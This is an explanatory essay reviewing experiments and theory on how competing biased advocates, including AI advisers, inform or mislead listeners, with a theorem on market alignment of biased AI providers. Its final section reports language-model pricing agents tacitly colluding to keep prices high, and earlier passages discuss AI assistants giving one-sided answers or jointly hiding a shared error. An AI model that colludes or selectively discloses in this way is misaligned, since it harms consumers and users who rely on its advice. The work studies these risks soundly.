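Listeners became no better at interpreting silence. The average number behind a silence fell from 1.85 to 1.62, because advocates now hid fewer middling numbers. The average guess hardly moved, from 2.29 to 2.23, so listeners overestimated the hidden numbers by more than before. Sheth had expected people to be more suspicious of a blank when they saw a revealed number beside it, but this made no measurable difference.

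Listeners still earned more under competition, because they encountered silence less often and guessed almost perfectly when an advocate revealed the number. They could also favor the advocate who had revealed something. When Sheth removes that advantage by counting both advocates equally, the gain falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.054).

Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found a less encouraging result in an experiment where buyers bid for goods. Sellers often reported information selectively, and buyers bid cautiously in response, but not cautiously enough. Competition made sellers disclose more, as in Sheth's experiment, but it also made buyers less skeptical, which canceled the benefit of the extra disclosure. They repeated the experiment and found the same result.

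Merely describing a situation as competitive rather than monopolistic had this effect on how buyers bid, even when the competition wasn't real. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to the Peltzman effect, named after an economist who argued that drivers take more risks when safety equipment makes them feel protected. Buyers seem to feel protected by competition in a similar way. A firm could exploit this by making its market look more competitive than it is.

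Differences in design may explain why the two experiments disagree about whether listeners end up better off. In Sheth's game, a revealed number is the whole truth, so listeners can be too trusting only when an advocate stays silent, and competition makes silence rarer. In the other experiment, sellers choose which facts to report, so buyers have to discount the reports as well, and being less skeptical affects how they judge most of what they see. Sheth's listeners also earned money for accuracy and could favor the more open advocate, whereas a bidder who is too optimistic pays too much. Finally, Sheth's advocates sent only numbers, which may have done less to make listeners feel like customers protected by a market. An experiment that changed one of these features at a time could test this explanation.

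### Three facts chosen from fifty

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured how much people miss when a single advocate selects the evidence. The participants were 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability, and its balls carry letters from A to D. In a red urn, 45 percent of the balls are A's and 10 percent are D's, and in a yellow urn these shares are reversed. The advocate sees the urn's color and some balls drawn from it, and may show the listener up to one ball or up to three, depending on the session. The listener then states how likely the urn is to be red, and the advocate earns more the higher that figure is. In some sessions the advocate sees only as many balls as can be shown. In others the advocate sees 10 or 50, and the listener knows how many.

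If the advocate has drawn one ball and shows an A, the urn is 82 percent likely to be red. If it has drawn fifty balls and picks an A to show, the A is almost no evidence of a red urn, because more than 99 percent of fifty-ball draws from a yellow urn also contain an A. On average, listeners put the chance of red at 82 percent in the first case and 64 percent in the second. They understood that the advocate was choosing which ball to show, but did not correct for it enough. Across all the messages in the sessions where advocates showed one ball out of fifty, listeners' answers were about ten percentage points higher than the advocates' actual behavior justified.

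Farina and colleagues also compare the information in the messages with what listeners learned from them, using the correlation between the urn's color and the listener's answer. When advocates could show three balls out of ten, a perfect reasoner would have reached a correlation of 0.82, and listeners reached 0.62. When they could show three out of fifty, a perfect reasoner would have reached 0.39, and listeners reached 0.15.

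Hiding evidence nearly disappeared in these larger pools. Advocates with no spare balls to choose from showed only about two thirds of the number allowed, while those with 10 or 50 showed almost the maximum. Listeners misjudged hidden evidence and selected evidence by similar amounts, but they met selected evidence far more often. A rule forcing advocates to disclose three facts would therefore do little good, because they already disclose three and choose the ones that most favor their case.

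In the three-from-fifty sessions, about 17 percent of advocates showed good letters when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow, although they earned less by doing so. Farina and colleagues call them "deception averse". They help explain why the messages were more informative than the theory predicted, with a correlation of 0.39 instead of the predicted 0.22.

The experiment had only one advocate, but judging by its numbers, a second might add little. Suppose a second advocate sees the same fifty balls, wants the listener to answer "yellow", and may also show three. If both always show their best balls, the listener sees three A's and three D's about 89 percent of the time whichever urn it is, and learns nothing from them. In the remaining cases, one advocate can't find three good balls, which reveals the color. A listener who had to name the color would be right about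 56 percent of the time, whether there were two advocates or one. Two campaign chatbots that each pick three votes from a long voting record could leave a voter in much the same position.

### What two liars cost

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, let advocates lie but charged them for it. In their experiment, 192 students at the University of Trento played online in groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero, and the listener had to guess whether it was positive ("black") or negative ("red"). Two advocates knew the number. One always wanted the listener to choose black, and the other always wanted red. In half the sessions both advocates reported a number to the listener, and in the rest only the one who wanted black did.

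An advocate earns 1,200 points if the listener picks its color and 400 otherwise, but loses 8⅓ points for every unit by which its report differs from the truth. A lie of 96 units therefore loses it 800 points, as much as a successful lie could gain. In principle, a listener can then learn the truth from the first advocate alone, by choosing black only if it reports 96 or more. If the true number is 10, claiming 96 loses the advocate 717 points, less than the 800 it gains by being believed. If the number is −10, the same claim loses it 883 points, more than it could gain. But the game has other equilibria in which lies succeed, with one advocate and with two, so theory does not settle whether adding a rival helps the listener.

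In an experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, listeners guessed correctly 72.2 percent of the time with one advocate and 74.0 percent with two, and they did not earn significantly more with two. Advocates with a rival were slightly less truthful, reporting the exact number 49 percent of the time instead of 57 percent. Each spent about as much on lying as a lone advocate did, so the total per group rose from 86 to 182 points a round. The three players' combined earnings fell from about 2,003 points to about 1,914, and the advocates bore the loss.

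Listeners who heard two advocates were about as accurate as those who heard one, but they could tell fairly well which of their guesses to trust. When the two reports pointed to the same color, listeners were right 95 percent of the time. When the reports conflicted, they were right 49 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. These figures imply that the reports agreed in a little more than half the rounds. Knowing when the advocates disagreed was of little use in this game because listeners had to guess at once. It might have helped a good deal if they could have waited, or paid to look up the number.

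Listeners with one advocate were in some ways too suspicious. The lone advocate reported a positive number in about 95 percent of the cases where black was correct and 39 percent of those where red was correct. Someone who always believed the color the report indicated would have been right about 78 percent of the time, six percentage points more than the real listeners. Unlike the students in Farina's experiment, who trusted selected facts too much, these students knew that the advocate might be lying and rejected some true reports as well as false ones.

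### Competing sellers and inflated claims

Albertazzi's listeners could compare two reports about the same number. Shoppers often can't check one seller's claim against another's, because each seller describes a different product. In *Trust me*, Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2025) studied that situation with 179 students at New York University.

Each seller has a product with a 60 percent chance of being bad. The seller tells the buyer either that it is good or that it is bad. If the buyer doesn't buy, both get 5. If the buyer buys a good product, both get 10. If the buyer buys a bad one, the seller gets 21 and the buyer gets nothing. Buying without any information is worth 4 to the buyer on average, less than the 5 from not buying. When sellers can say anything without penalty, the theory therefore predicts no sales.

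To create something like a conscience, the experimenters charged some sellers for lying and some for disappointing the buyer, and they charged buyers for being disappointed. These charges allow claims to be partly believable. In the competitive version, the buyer hears two such sellers and picks one, and the other gets nothing. In the most informative equilibrium, competition should raise the buyer's expected payoff from 5.70 to 6.02, because the buyer has two chances of finding a good product.

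In the laboratory, competition between sellers reduced what both buyers and sellers earned. Agranov and colleagues explain that buyers tend to choose whoever claims to have a good product, so an honest seller with a bad one risks being passed over. Sellers lied more under competition, and even more when they saw their rival lying. Buyers interpreted claims correctly when they faced one seller, but they kept interpreting them the same way when they faced two, even though a claim of quality was now weaker evidence. Competition increased sales, but the products sold were worse.

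Agranov and colleagues consider two explanations for the buyers' mistake. Buyers may have relied on the widespread belief that competition is good for consumers, which fits what Penczynski and colleagues found when they changed only the description of the market. Or the feedback buyers received in the competitive game may have given them less reason to revise their beliefs. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because buyers' beliefs changed more slowly when sellers competed.

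Buyers don't always fail this way. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Alessandra Casella and others in which competition also inflated the messages, but listeners mostly discounted them and acted as before. In a 2014 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang, competition made a market more efficient when buyers and sellers couldn't communicate and less efficient when they could. Andreas Born (2020) found that competition made a difference only in the early rounds, whereas the losses in Agranov's experiment remained after players had learned the game.

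### One question or two

Other experiments used cheap talk to test whether a second advocate helps when both are biased. The results are mixed for questions about a single quantity. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) had two biased committee members advise a legislature. Their advice improved its decisions, but hearing two members did not make the legislature significantly better informed than hearing one. According to Wu and Ye, the experimenters explained this by saying that the additional information tended to confuse the person deciding.

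Albertazzi and colleagues report in their survey of earlier work that William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon (2019) also found no gain from a second expert when the two spoke in turn. In both experiments, lone experts revealed more than theory predicted, so a second expert had less to add. The listener did better in an earlier experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), coming close to learning the full truth. In that experiment, the two experts spoke simultaneously, and each knew its own bias but the listener did not.

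Listeners do better when the question has two parts and each expert is unbiased about one of them. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the simplest case, with two yes-or-no facts to learn. Listeners could extract more information from two experts than from one. The amount depended partly on whether an expert shared the listener's interest in one of the facts and on how many different messages the experts could send. In a 2011 version, Lai and colleagues found that listeners identified both facts correctly significantly more often with two experts than in a control game with one.

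Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested a wider range of biases. Listeners learned the whole truth in certain settings but usually only part of it, and experts tended to exaggerate. An earlier version, *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*, attributes the incomplete learning mostly to the listeners, because the experts' messages together contained nearly enough information to reveal the whole truth. Listeners used the messages well when the biases made it obvious which expert to trust on each topic, but they did badly when they had to combine what the experts said about both topics.

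The data center example from the theory shows why combining the experts' reports is hard. Suppose the center will bring 1,000 jobs and add $20 a month to electricity bills. One expert exaggerates both effects and reports 1,500 jobs and $30. The other exaggerates the jobs but understates the increase in bills, reporting 1,500 jobs and $10. A voter who considers each topic separately will believe the figure of 1,500 jobs because two opposed experts agree on it.

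The voter could do better by knowing only the direction of each expert's bias. If the first expert always adds 50 jobs for every dollar it adds to the bill, these distortions cancel out when the voter subtracts 50 times the bill from the number of jobs, so the result, zero, is correct. If the second expert adds 50 jobs for every dollar it takes off the bill, the number of jobs plus 50 times the bill is also correct, at 2,000. Only 1,000 jobs and a $20 bill fit both results. Few people would think of doing this, and the students in the experiment mostly treated the two topics as separate choices.

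### How far student advocates resemble AI advocates

The findings about listeners probably carry over to chatbots better than those about advocates, because the listeners in these games were students and chatbot users are human too. If anything, chatbot users have a harder task. Albertazzi's listeners knew exactly what each advocate wanted and what lying cost, and Farina's knew how many balls the advocate had drawn. Voters texting with a campaign's bot know less, though they can ask follow-up questions or look things up, which these games did not allow.

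Most of the designs also matched players with new partners every round, so advocates could not build a reputation. AI companies deal with the same customers repeatedly and may lose them if a lie is discovered. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2019) suggests that reputation only partly prevents lying. In its game, experts make announcements to investors, who can later detect some lies but not others. When experts could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. Competition without reputation increased risky lies and never protected investment. A chatbot that gives a true but one-sided answer would be even harder to catch than one that tells a deniable lie.

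Replacing the student advocates with AI systems could help listeners or hurt them. Students make mistakes, and in Wu and Ye's game those mistakes let the first advocate get away with an imperfect detector. An AI rival that always found the best reply could push the first advocate toward the perfect detector, as the theory predicts. But some students also have scruples, and these helped listeners. If every advocate in Farina's three-from-fifty game had selected evidence as ruthlessly as the theory assumes, even a perfect reasoner would have learned much less. Whether an AI advocate has such scruples depends on its training and its operator's instructions.

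The messages in most of these games were numbers, letters or a choice between two fixed sentences, so we can learn little from them about the effects of eloquence, flattery or the amount of argument a chatbot can produce. The experiments test only how well people judge how much to believe a statement when they know what the speaker wants. Students were uneven at this even in simple games with a few balls and two speakers.

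The penalty for lying in Albertazzi's game also doesn't automatically apply to AI systems. Without that penalty, the theory predicts that the listener would have learned nothing from either one advocate or two. An AI system can write a false claim as easily as a true one, so it faces a penalty for lying only if training, law or the loss of customers imposes one.

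## Can a market of AI systems with different biases serve a user as well as an unbiased one?

A user who can't find an unbiased AI adviser may still be able to consult several biased ones. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues prove that competing biased advisers can serve the user almost as well as a single adviser whose goals exactly match the user's. The result is about the quality of the user's decisions, so the user has to learn which action is best, but not everything the advisers know.

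The formal model has one user and several providers, who can be AI companies or the AI systems themselves. The user must choose an action, and the best choice depends partly on facts that only the providers know. First, the providers simultaneously commit to policies that fix how each provider's AI will reply at every point in any conversation. The user sees these policies and decides how to question each AI. The AIs then receive the facts, the conversations take place, and the user acts. Each provider cares about what the user does, but not about whose advice the user followed.

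### Biases that cancel

Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the truth is y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the payoffs of the k providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. *Market alignment* holds with error ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every truth

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

This means that some weighted average of the providers' goals, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's goal. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every outcome's value changes nobody's preferences. No single provider's goal has to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

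Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose the maker of drug A sponsors one adviser and the maker of drug B sponsors another. Each adviser's goal is the same as the doctor's, the patient's health (on a scale of 100), plus 20 points whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, the average of the advisers' goals is the patient's health plus 10 points, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Subtracting 10 gives the doctor's goal exactly, so ε is 0.

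Suppose 60 percent of patients do better on drug A, 40 percent do better on drug B, and taking the wrong drug lowers a patient's health by 10 points. If adviser A is the only adviser, it recommends drug A to everyone. The doctor agrees because drug A is more likely to be right, and patients lose 4 points on average. Once adviser B enters the market, it gains by identifying the patients who need drug B, since it values each one's 10-point health improvement and gets a bonus of 20 for the prescription. Adviser B would also gain if the other patients were prescribed drug B, but adviser A gains by exposing those recommendations as wrong. The doctor ends up prescribing the right drug to everyone.

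### Why some provider would break ranks

By the general theorem, in any equilibrium the user's expected payoff V is at most 2ε below V*, the expected payoff with a perfectly aligned adviser. The proof has four steps.

1. Imagine that one provider switches to the ideal policy, the one a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user could ignore everybody else, and so would get at least V*.
2. In an equilibrium no provider gains by switching. Each provider's payoff after its own switch to the ideal policy is therefore no higher than its payoff now.
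3. The switch leads to the same outcome whichever provider makes it, because the user learns the best action and takes it regardless of who revealed it. The inequalities from step 2 can therefore be averaged with the weights w₁ to wₖ. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs is no higher under the ideal policy than in the equilibrium.
4. By market alignment, that average is at least V* − c − ε under the ideal policy and at most V − c + ε in the equilibrium. So V* − ε ≤ V + ε, which means that V is at least V* − 2ε.

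In the medical example, when patients lose 4 points on average from bad prescribing, the two advisers also lose 8 points between them. Honest advice would recover those 8 points and leave the total of the bonuses unchanged, so at least one adviser would gain by giving it.

A lone adviser faces no such pressure. In Yachbes and Tardos's yes-or-no model, a user with only one adviser closes at most half the gap between guessing and full knowledge.

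Step 3 assumes that a provider could convey the best action, an assumption that fails if the conversation is too short or the messages too crude. Step 1 assumes that every provider could deploy the ideal policy if it wanted to. This is doubtful if a company's model is biased because the company doesn't know how to build an unbiased one. In that case, the theorem applies only if the AI systems are themselves the strategic players and could give ideal advice but prefer not to.

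The providers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a trial in which two thirds of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor's and defense lawyer's goals add up exactly to the judge's. Each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict everyone without further evidence. The defense lawyer runs a test that clears all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. The judge then gets two thirds of the verdicts right, the same as by convicting everyone. Asking several chatbots the same question may therefore help little if their makers have not adapted to one another.

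### When no drug is the best treatment

The biases of the two medical advisers cancel only because the doctor always prescribes something. If "no drug" is also possible, both advisers lean towards prescribing. If the bonus is b, the average of their goals adds b/2 to the value of either drug and nothing to "no drug". Adding the best constant, −b/4, to that average still overvalues each drug by b/4 and undervalues "no drug" by b/4. So ε is b/4 and the theorem allows a loss of up to b/2, which is 10 points when the bonus is 20.

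Losses of this size can occur. Suppose the doctor already knows which of two drugs would suit each patient, with half suited to each, while the advisers know only whether the patient needs a drug at all. One patient in five does, and gains 50 points from it. The others, if treated, lose 8 points to side effects. Without advice the doctor treats everyone, because the average gain of 10 points outweighs the average loss of 6.4. By identifying the patients who need no treatment, an adviser would save each of them 8 points but give up a bonus of 20 on half of them, or 10 points per patient. It is therefore an equilibrium for both advisers to stay silent, which leaves patients 6.4 points worse off on average than honest advice would. If the side effects cost 12 points instead of 8, either adviser would speak up.

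The advisers would also speak up if they could see which drug the doctor had in mind, because each would then expose unnecessary prescriptions of the other's drug. But if both earned the bonus on any prescription, neither would have a reason to expose anything. In that case ε is b/2, and adding ten more advisers with the same bonus would not reduce it. Competition removes the part of the bias on which providers differ and leaves the part they share. For example, assistants that all earn money from advertising would share a bias towards encouraging the user to buy something.

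The same applies to mistakes in training. Collina and colleagues consider developers who all aim at the user's goal but miss it by independent random errors. The errors average out, so market alignment holds with high probability once there are enough models. Their formula gives about 1,660 models for ten actions, ten possible truths, an ε of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but only a few companies train leading models, and errors their models share don't average out.

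### Users who make mistakes, and users who keep one adviser

The theorem so far assumes a user who draws perfect conclusions. Collina and colleagues extend it to a user who reports honest beliefs in every round of conversation and then chooses somewhat randomly, picking better-looking actions more often. They also assume that the user's knowledge overlaps with the providers', so that learning one makes the other less valuable. The user then loses at most 2ε, plus a term for errors in judging the actions and a term for random choice that shrinks as the user becomes more consistent.

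This guarantee is weak in practice. Even with only two actions and an ε of 0, the formula guarantees a payoff within 0.2 of the best possible only after more than 10²⁴ rounds of conversation. Real conversations might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

A simpler arrangement gives a stronger result. The user evaluates every provider's policy, picks the best one and then consults only that provider. The user again loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned adviser. This holds whether or not anyone could convey the best action, because the comparison is with what an aligned adviser could achieve in the same conversation. The proof is nearly the same. If the user were doing worse than the bound, any provider could attract the user by offering the ideal policy, and at least one of them would gain from doing so. A company that also earned a subscription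 fee would have another reason to make that offer.

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that choosing one expert can be better than hearing them all. In its example, a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each of two experts has a small chance, say 10 percent, of wanting what the policymaker wants. Otherwise the expert is biased and wants the policy adopted regardless. Each expert knows whether they are biased, but nobody else does.

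| How the policymaker gets advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| From the only expert available | 55% |
| From two experts, hearing both (one possible equilibrium) | 59.5% |
| From one of two experts, chosen after comparing their policies | 100% |

If the policymaker hears both experts, a biased expert loses nothing by always recommending adoption, because the recommendation fails only when the other expert happens to be honest. If the policymaker instead picks one expert, a rival can copy the chosen expert's policy and add a little more truth, only in cases where the rival wants the truth told. The policymaker and the rival both prefer the new policy, and this process repeats until the policy is fully informative.

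Gradwohl and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is fully informative as long as each expert has some chance, however small, of sharing the listener's preference. If that chance is zero and both experts have the same bias, the policymaker can end up back at 50 percent. Market alignment doesn't require a chance that any provider is honest, but it does require the providers' biases to offset each other. Both results assume the listener notices which policy is better even when the difference is tiny.

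### Can users know the policies?

A doctor might compare medical advisers by trying them on past cases with known outcomes, but many questions have no such record. A patient who recovers on drug A never finds out whether drug B would have worked better, and a voter never finds out how the losing candidate would have governed. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the user knows each adviser's policy and how likely each possible truth is.

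It also assumes that the policies stay fixed, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues say an AI adviser can't credibly promise. Their own number game partly answers this objection, because the models added their bias to the truth so regularly that a user could learn the pattern from experience, without any promise that it would continue.

But the habit depended on the instructions. When the prompt named the number of intervals that cheap-talk theory predicts, reasoning models gave a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the size of the bias. The other models did so in at most 0.5 percent. The reasoning models could therefore be vague in the way the theory describes, and an operator could instruct them to be. A company can also change its model's instructions overnight, after users have finished comparing models. Collina and colleagues accept that theoretical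 models without commitment may fit better as AI agents come to remember and adapt over time.

Companies may even prefer not to be held to a policy. In another example by Gradwohl and colleagues, two lobbyists advise a regulator on restricting e-cigarettes. If both commit and the regulator picks one, each lobbyist expects a payoff of 0.4. If neither can commit, they may reveal nothing and get 0.5 each. Commitment helps a lobbyist with no rival, who would get 0.9, but it can hurt lobbyists who compete. A company that faces rivals may therefore have reason to keep its model's policy hard to inspect.

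The theorem also requires the market to reach an equilibrium. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with two advocates, finding one advocate's best reply to the other is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because each message from a rival leaves the listener with different beliefs, and the advocate must design one policy that works across all of them. Finding an equilibrium is also intractable in general. The advocates face both problems, although Collina and colleagues describe the first as the listener's.

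The proof of the 2ε bound requires only that no provider would gain by switching to the ideal policy, which is a weaker condition than a full equilibrium. But companies that adjust their models a little at a time might never try that switch. Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to search for outcomes where no advocate gains from a small change, and found some that the advocates preferred to full revelation.

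### One policy for everyone, or one for each user

A real provider serves many users who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that when each user picks one provider, competition's ability to serve them all depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

In a simple example, two users want to know the same fact. Provider 1 gets one point if the first user learns it and two points if the second user doesn't. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If each provider must give both users the same answer, informing both earns it one point and informing neither earns it two. Both providers therefore stay silent, even though each user has a provider that wants that user informed.

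If the providers can personalize their answers, provider 1 tells the first user the fact and provider 2 tells the second. Both users learn it, and each provider ends up with one point instead of two. Personalization lets competition work separately for each user. Collina and colleagues prove that every user then does nearly as well as with an aligned adviser, provided that each provider's goal splits into a separate part for each user and that a weighted combination of the providers' parts for a given user comes close to that user's goal. The aligned adviser in this comparison knows only what the relevant providers all know, so the guarantee doesn't cover a fact that only one provider knows.

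New users can't weaken this guarantee for existing users, whatever the new users want, but they can if a provider uses one policy for everyone. In the paper's example, a provider tells its only user the truth until a second user arrives whom it would rather keep ignorant. It then informs neither user, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

The users in this model respond perfectly to whatever they hear, so personalization gives providers no way to exploit anyone's weaknesses.

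### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect models can come closer to a user's goal than any one of them. In the first test, GPT-4.1 mini was told to answer as an everyday person and rated the morality of 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. These ratings stood in for the user's goal, and the providers were the same model given 100 rewordings of that instruction. In the second test, the user's goal was the average human rating of films in the MovieLens database, and the providers were again versions of a model given 100 differently worded prompts. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version on ETHICS and 71 percent lower on MovieLens. Weighting all versions equally did badly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single version.

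In a third test, they used the OpinionQA dataset to compare nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The best weighted combinations of models again came closer to those answers than any single model did, and generally improved as more models were added.

These tests support the idea that mixtures can be better aligned than their parts, but they measure average error. In the theorem, ε is the largest error for any action and any truth. If every model is biased in the same direction on one question, ε can be large while the average barely changes. The first two tests also created bias by rewording a prompt, and commercial interests could well produce biases that are larger and more alike.

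The personalization study used the same surveys, with demographic groups as the users. More models again improved the fit, though "very conservative" respondents were consistently the hardest ideological group to match. Providers with one policy for everyone must meet a stricter condition, that each provider's goal is a weighted sum of the users' goals. The error was 30 to 40 percent larger under this condition, and the loss bound multiplies that error by a factor that grows when some group gets little weight from every provider. For the worst-served group, this factor was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two more models reduced the factor by orders of magnitude.

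Collina and colleagues also simulated markets in which the user picks one of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's results.

One of these markets shows how competition can help even when market alignment is poor. Five providers advise on three situations, which can be taken as equally likely. In each situation, a safe option is worth 0.78 to the user and 0.70 to every provider. A better option is worth 0.92 to the user, 0.95 to one provider and only 0.10 to the other four. The favored provider differs in each situation.

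All five providers would be better off if the user always took the safe option. But a provider can win the user by recommending the better option in the situation where that provider gains from it, and the safe option elsewhere. A rival then has to match that recommendation and also recommend the better option in the situation where the rival gains. Another rival does the same for the last situation. The user's average payoff rises from 0.78 to 0.92. The payoffs of the three providers that made these offers fall from 0.70 to about 0.38, and those of the other two fall to 0.10.

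## When do rival advocates gain by keeping quiet together?

The five providers in that last market would all have earned more if none of them had tried to win the user over. In the model, they choose their policies only once, so each pursues its own immediate gain. Companies that compete for years may learn to hold back together.

Two advocates can't both gain from keeping quiet if their interests are strictly opposed. Their payoffs then add up to the same total whether they speak or stay silent, so any silence that helps one hurts the other. Training schemes for AI debate use this fact when they make one debater's win the other's loss. But such a scheme rules out collusion only if its rewards cover everything the advocates care about. Two rival AI assistants may both depend on users trusting AI advice, and then neither gains by publicizing an error they both make. Sellers whose products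 share a weakness are in a similar position.

### Two sellers with the same bad battery

Suppose two firms sell electric scooters whose batteries fade after a year. Each firm has a sales chatbot, and new shoppers arrive every month. A chatbot can either say nothing about batteries or tell shoppers that the rival's fade. If both stay silent, each firm earns 3 a month. If only one exposes its rival, it earns 4 and the rival earns 1. If both do, some shoppers give up on scooters, and each firm earns 2.

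If the firms compete for just one month, each earns more by exposing its rival, whether the rival stays silent (4 rather than 3) or talks (2 rather than 1). Both firms therefore talk, and shoppers learn about both batteries. Collusion would keep these shoppers ignorant, whereas the two drug firms discussed earlier would have told consumers more if they had colluded.

Now suppose the firms compete every month, and each stays silent until the other exposes it, then exposes the other forever. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next month's profit relative to this month's. Permanent silence is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Breaking the silence is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). The firm that breaks it gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later month, so silence is at least as profitable when δ is one half or more.

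A firm that expects to be in business for years would weight next month's profit at far more than one half, so the condition is easy to meet. The firms also don't need an agreement, since each only has to expect the other to retaliate. But exposing each other every month is also an equilibrium for any δ, so the theory shows only that silence can last.

### More sellers, newcomers and slow detection

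The more sellers there are, the harder it is for them all to stay silent. Suppose the sellers share a total monthly profit of 6 when all are silent and 4 when all talk, and a seller who alone exposes the rest earns 4 that month. With two sellers, these are the same payoffs as before. With three, each earns 2 from silence, so a seller who breaks it gains 2 at once but loses two thirds of a point every month afterwards. Silence then lasts only if sellers value next month's profit at least 0.75 times as much as this month's. That threshold rises to 0.875 with five sellers and about 0.94 with ten.

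The prospect of a newcomer can end the silence before anyone arrives. Suppose δ is 0.6, above the one half that two firms need to stay silent. Now add a 20 percent chance each month that a firm with a good battery will enter and tell shoppers everything, which would end the silence. Future profits from silence then count for only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is below one half, so both firms talk immediately.

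A firm also has to notice that its rival has exposed it before it can retaliate. If noticing takes k months, the firms will stay silent only if δᵏ is at least one half. That requires a δ of at least 0.71 for a two-month delay and 0.94 for a year. Because chatbots talk to customers one at a time, exposure by a chatbot is harder for a rival to see than exposure in a public advertisement, so silence is less stable.

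### When every disclosure invites a reply

Advocates who meet only once can also stay silent if they take turns. Suppose the scooter firms post on a review site that keeps the discussion open until neither has anything to add. If one firm exposes the other's battery, the other does the same, because that raises its payoff from 1 to 2. Each firm can see that speaking first would leave it with 2 instead of 3, so neither speaks. If the site instead guaranteed one firm the last word, that firm would expose a silent rival. The other would foresee this and speak first, and shoppers would learn everything.

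Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that rival advocates can keep quiet together even if every advocate could supply any missing fact and always had another chance to speak. An advocate may hold back information it would like the listener to have because it expects the replies to reveal something worse for it.

Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, study advocates who choose their tests in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier choices. They have in mind cases such as the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which each side's economist analyzed the same data and then answered the other. They prove that any equilibrium result can also arise when only the first advocate reveals anything. The later advocates still affect the result because they would reveal more if the first left the listener with a belief they wanted to change.

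In one of their examples, this threat makes a second advocate harmful. The listener starts out 75 percent sure of a claim. Alone, the first advocate would choose a test that leaves the listener at either 50 or 100 percent, with equal probability. If a second advocate speaks afterwards, it would respond to a listener at 50 percent with a further test, which would move the listener to 0 or 67 percent. The first advocate avoids this by choosing a weaker test that leaves the listener at 67 or 100 percent. The listener then becomes certain only a quarter of the time instead of half. If the second advocate had gone first, the listener would have learned the truth.

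Li and Norman show that, ties aside, adding an advocate at the start of the speaking order never makes the result less informative, but adding one later can reduce how much listeners learn. They also find that speaking in turn is never more informative than speaking simultaneously, assuming that advocates don't randomize and that each can aim a test at exactly the cases another test leaves in doubt, as the two lawyers could in the courtroom. Their earlier paper, *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (2018), gives examples where an extra advocate reduces information if either assumption fails.

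More rounds of rebuttal make little difference in their model, because an advocate can say everything in its last turn. They suggest that real debates need several rounds because a single argument can convey only so much information. Whatever order the advocates speak in, the listener learns the truth if, for every belief that would leave the listener unsure of the truth and torn between actions, at least one advocate would prefer the truth to come out. The scooter firms don't meet this condition, because both earn more when shoppers know nothing than when they know everything.

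### Language models that keep prices high

In pricing experiments, language models have reached this kind of cooperation without anyone asking for it. Price competition has the same structure as the scooter game. A seller earns most by undercutting a rival who keeps prices high, less if both keep them high, less again if both cut, and least if only the rival cuts.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, kept notes for themselves, and could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The competitive price, at which neither firm would gain by changing its price for one round, was 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. When the instructions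 stressed profitability, the agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions included the point that a lower price sells more, the average price was still about 1.69.

Fear of retaliation seems to be part of the reason. Of the 239 sentences in the agents' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a higher price than it had the first time. Agents also tended to cut or raise their prices after a rival did the same. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profitability, and the average price was 1.79.

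In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 to test the conditions that should break up cooperation.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
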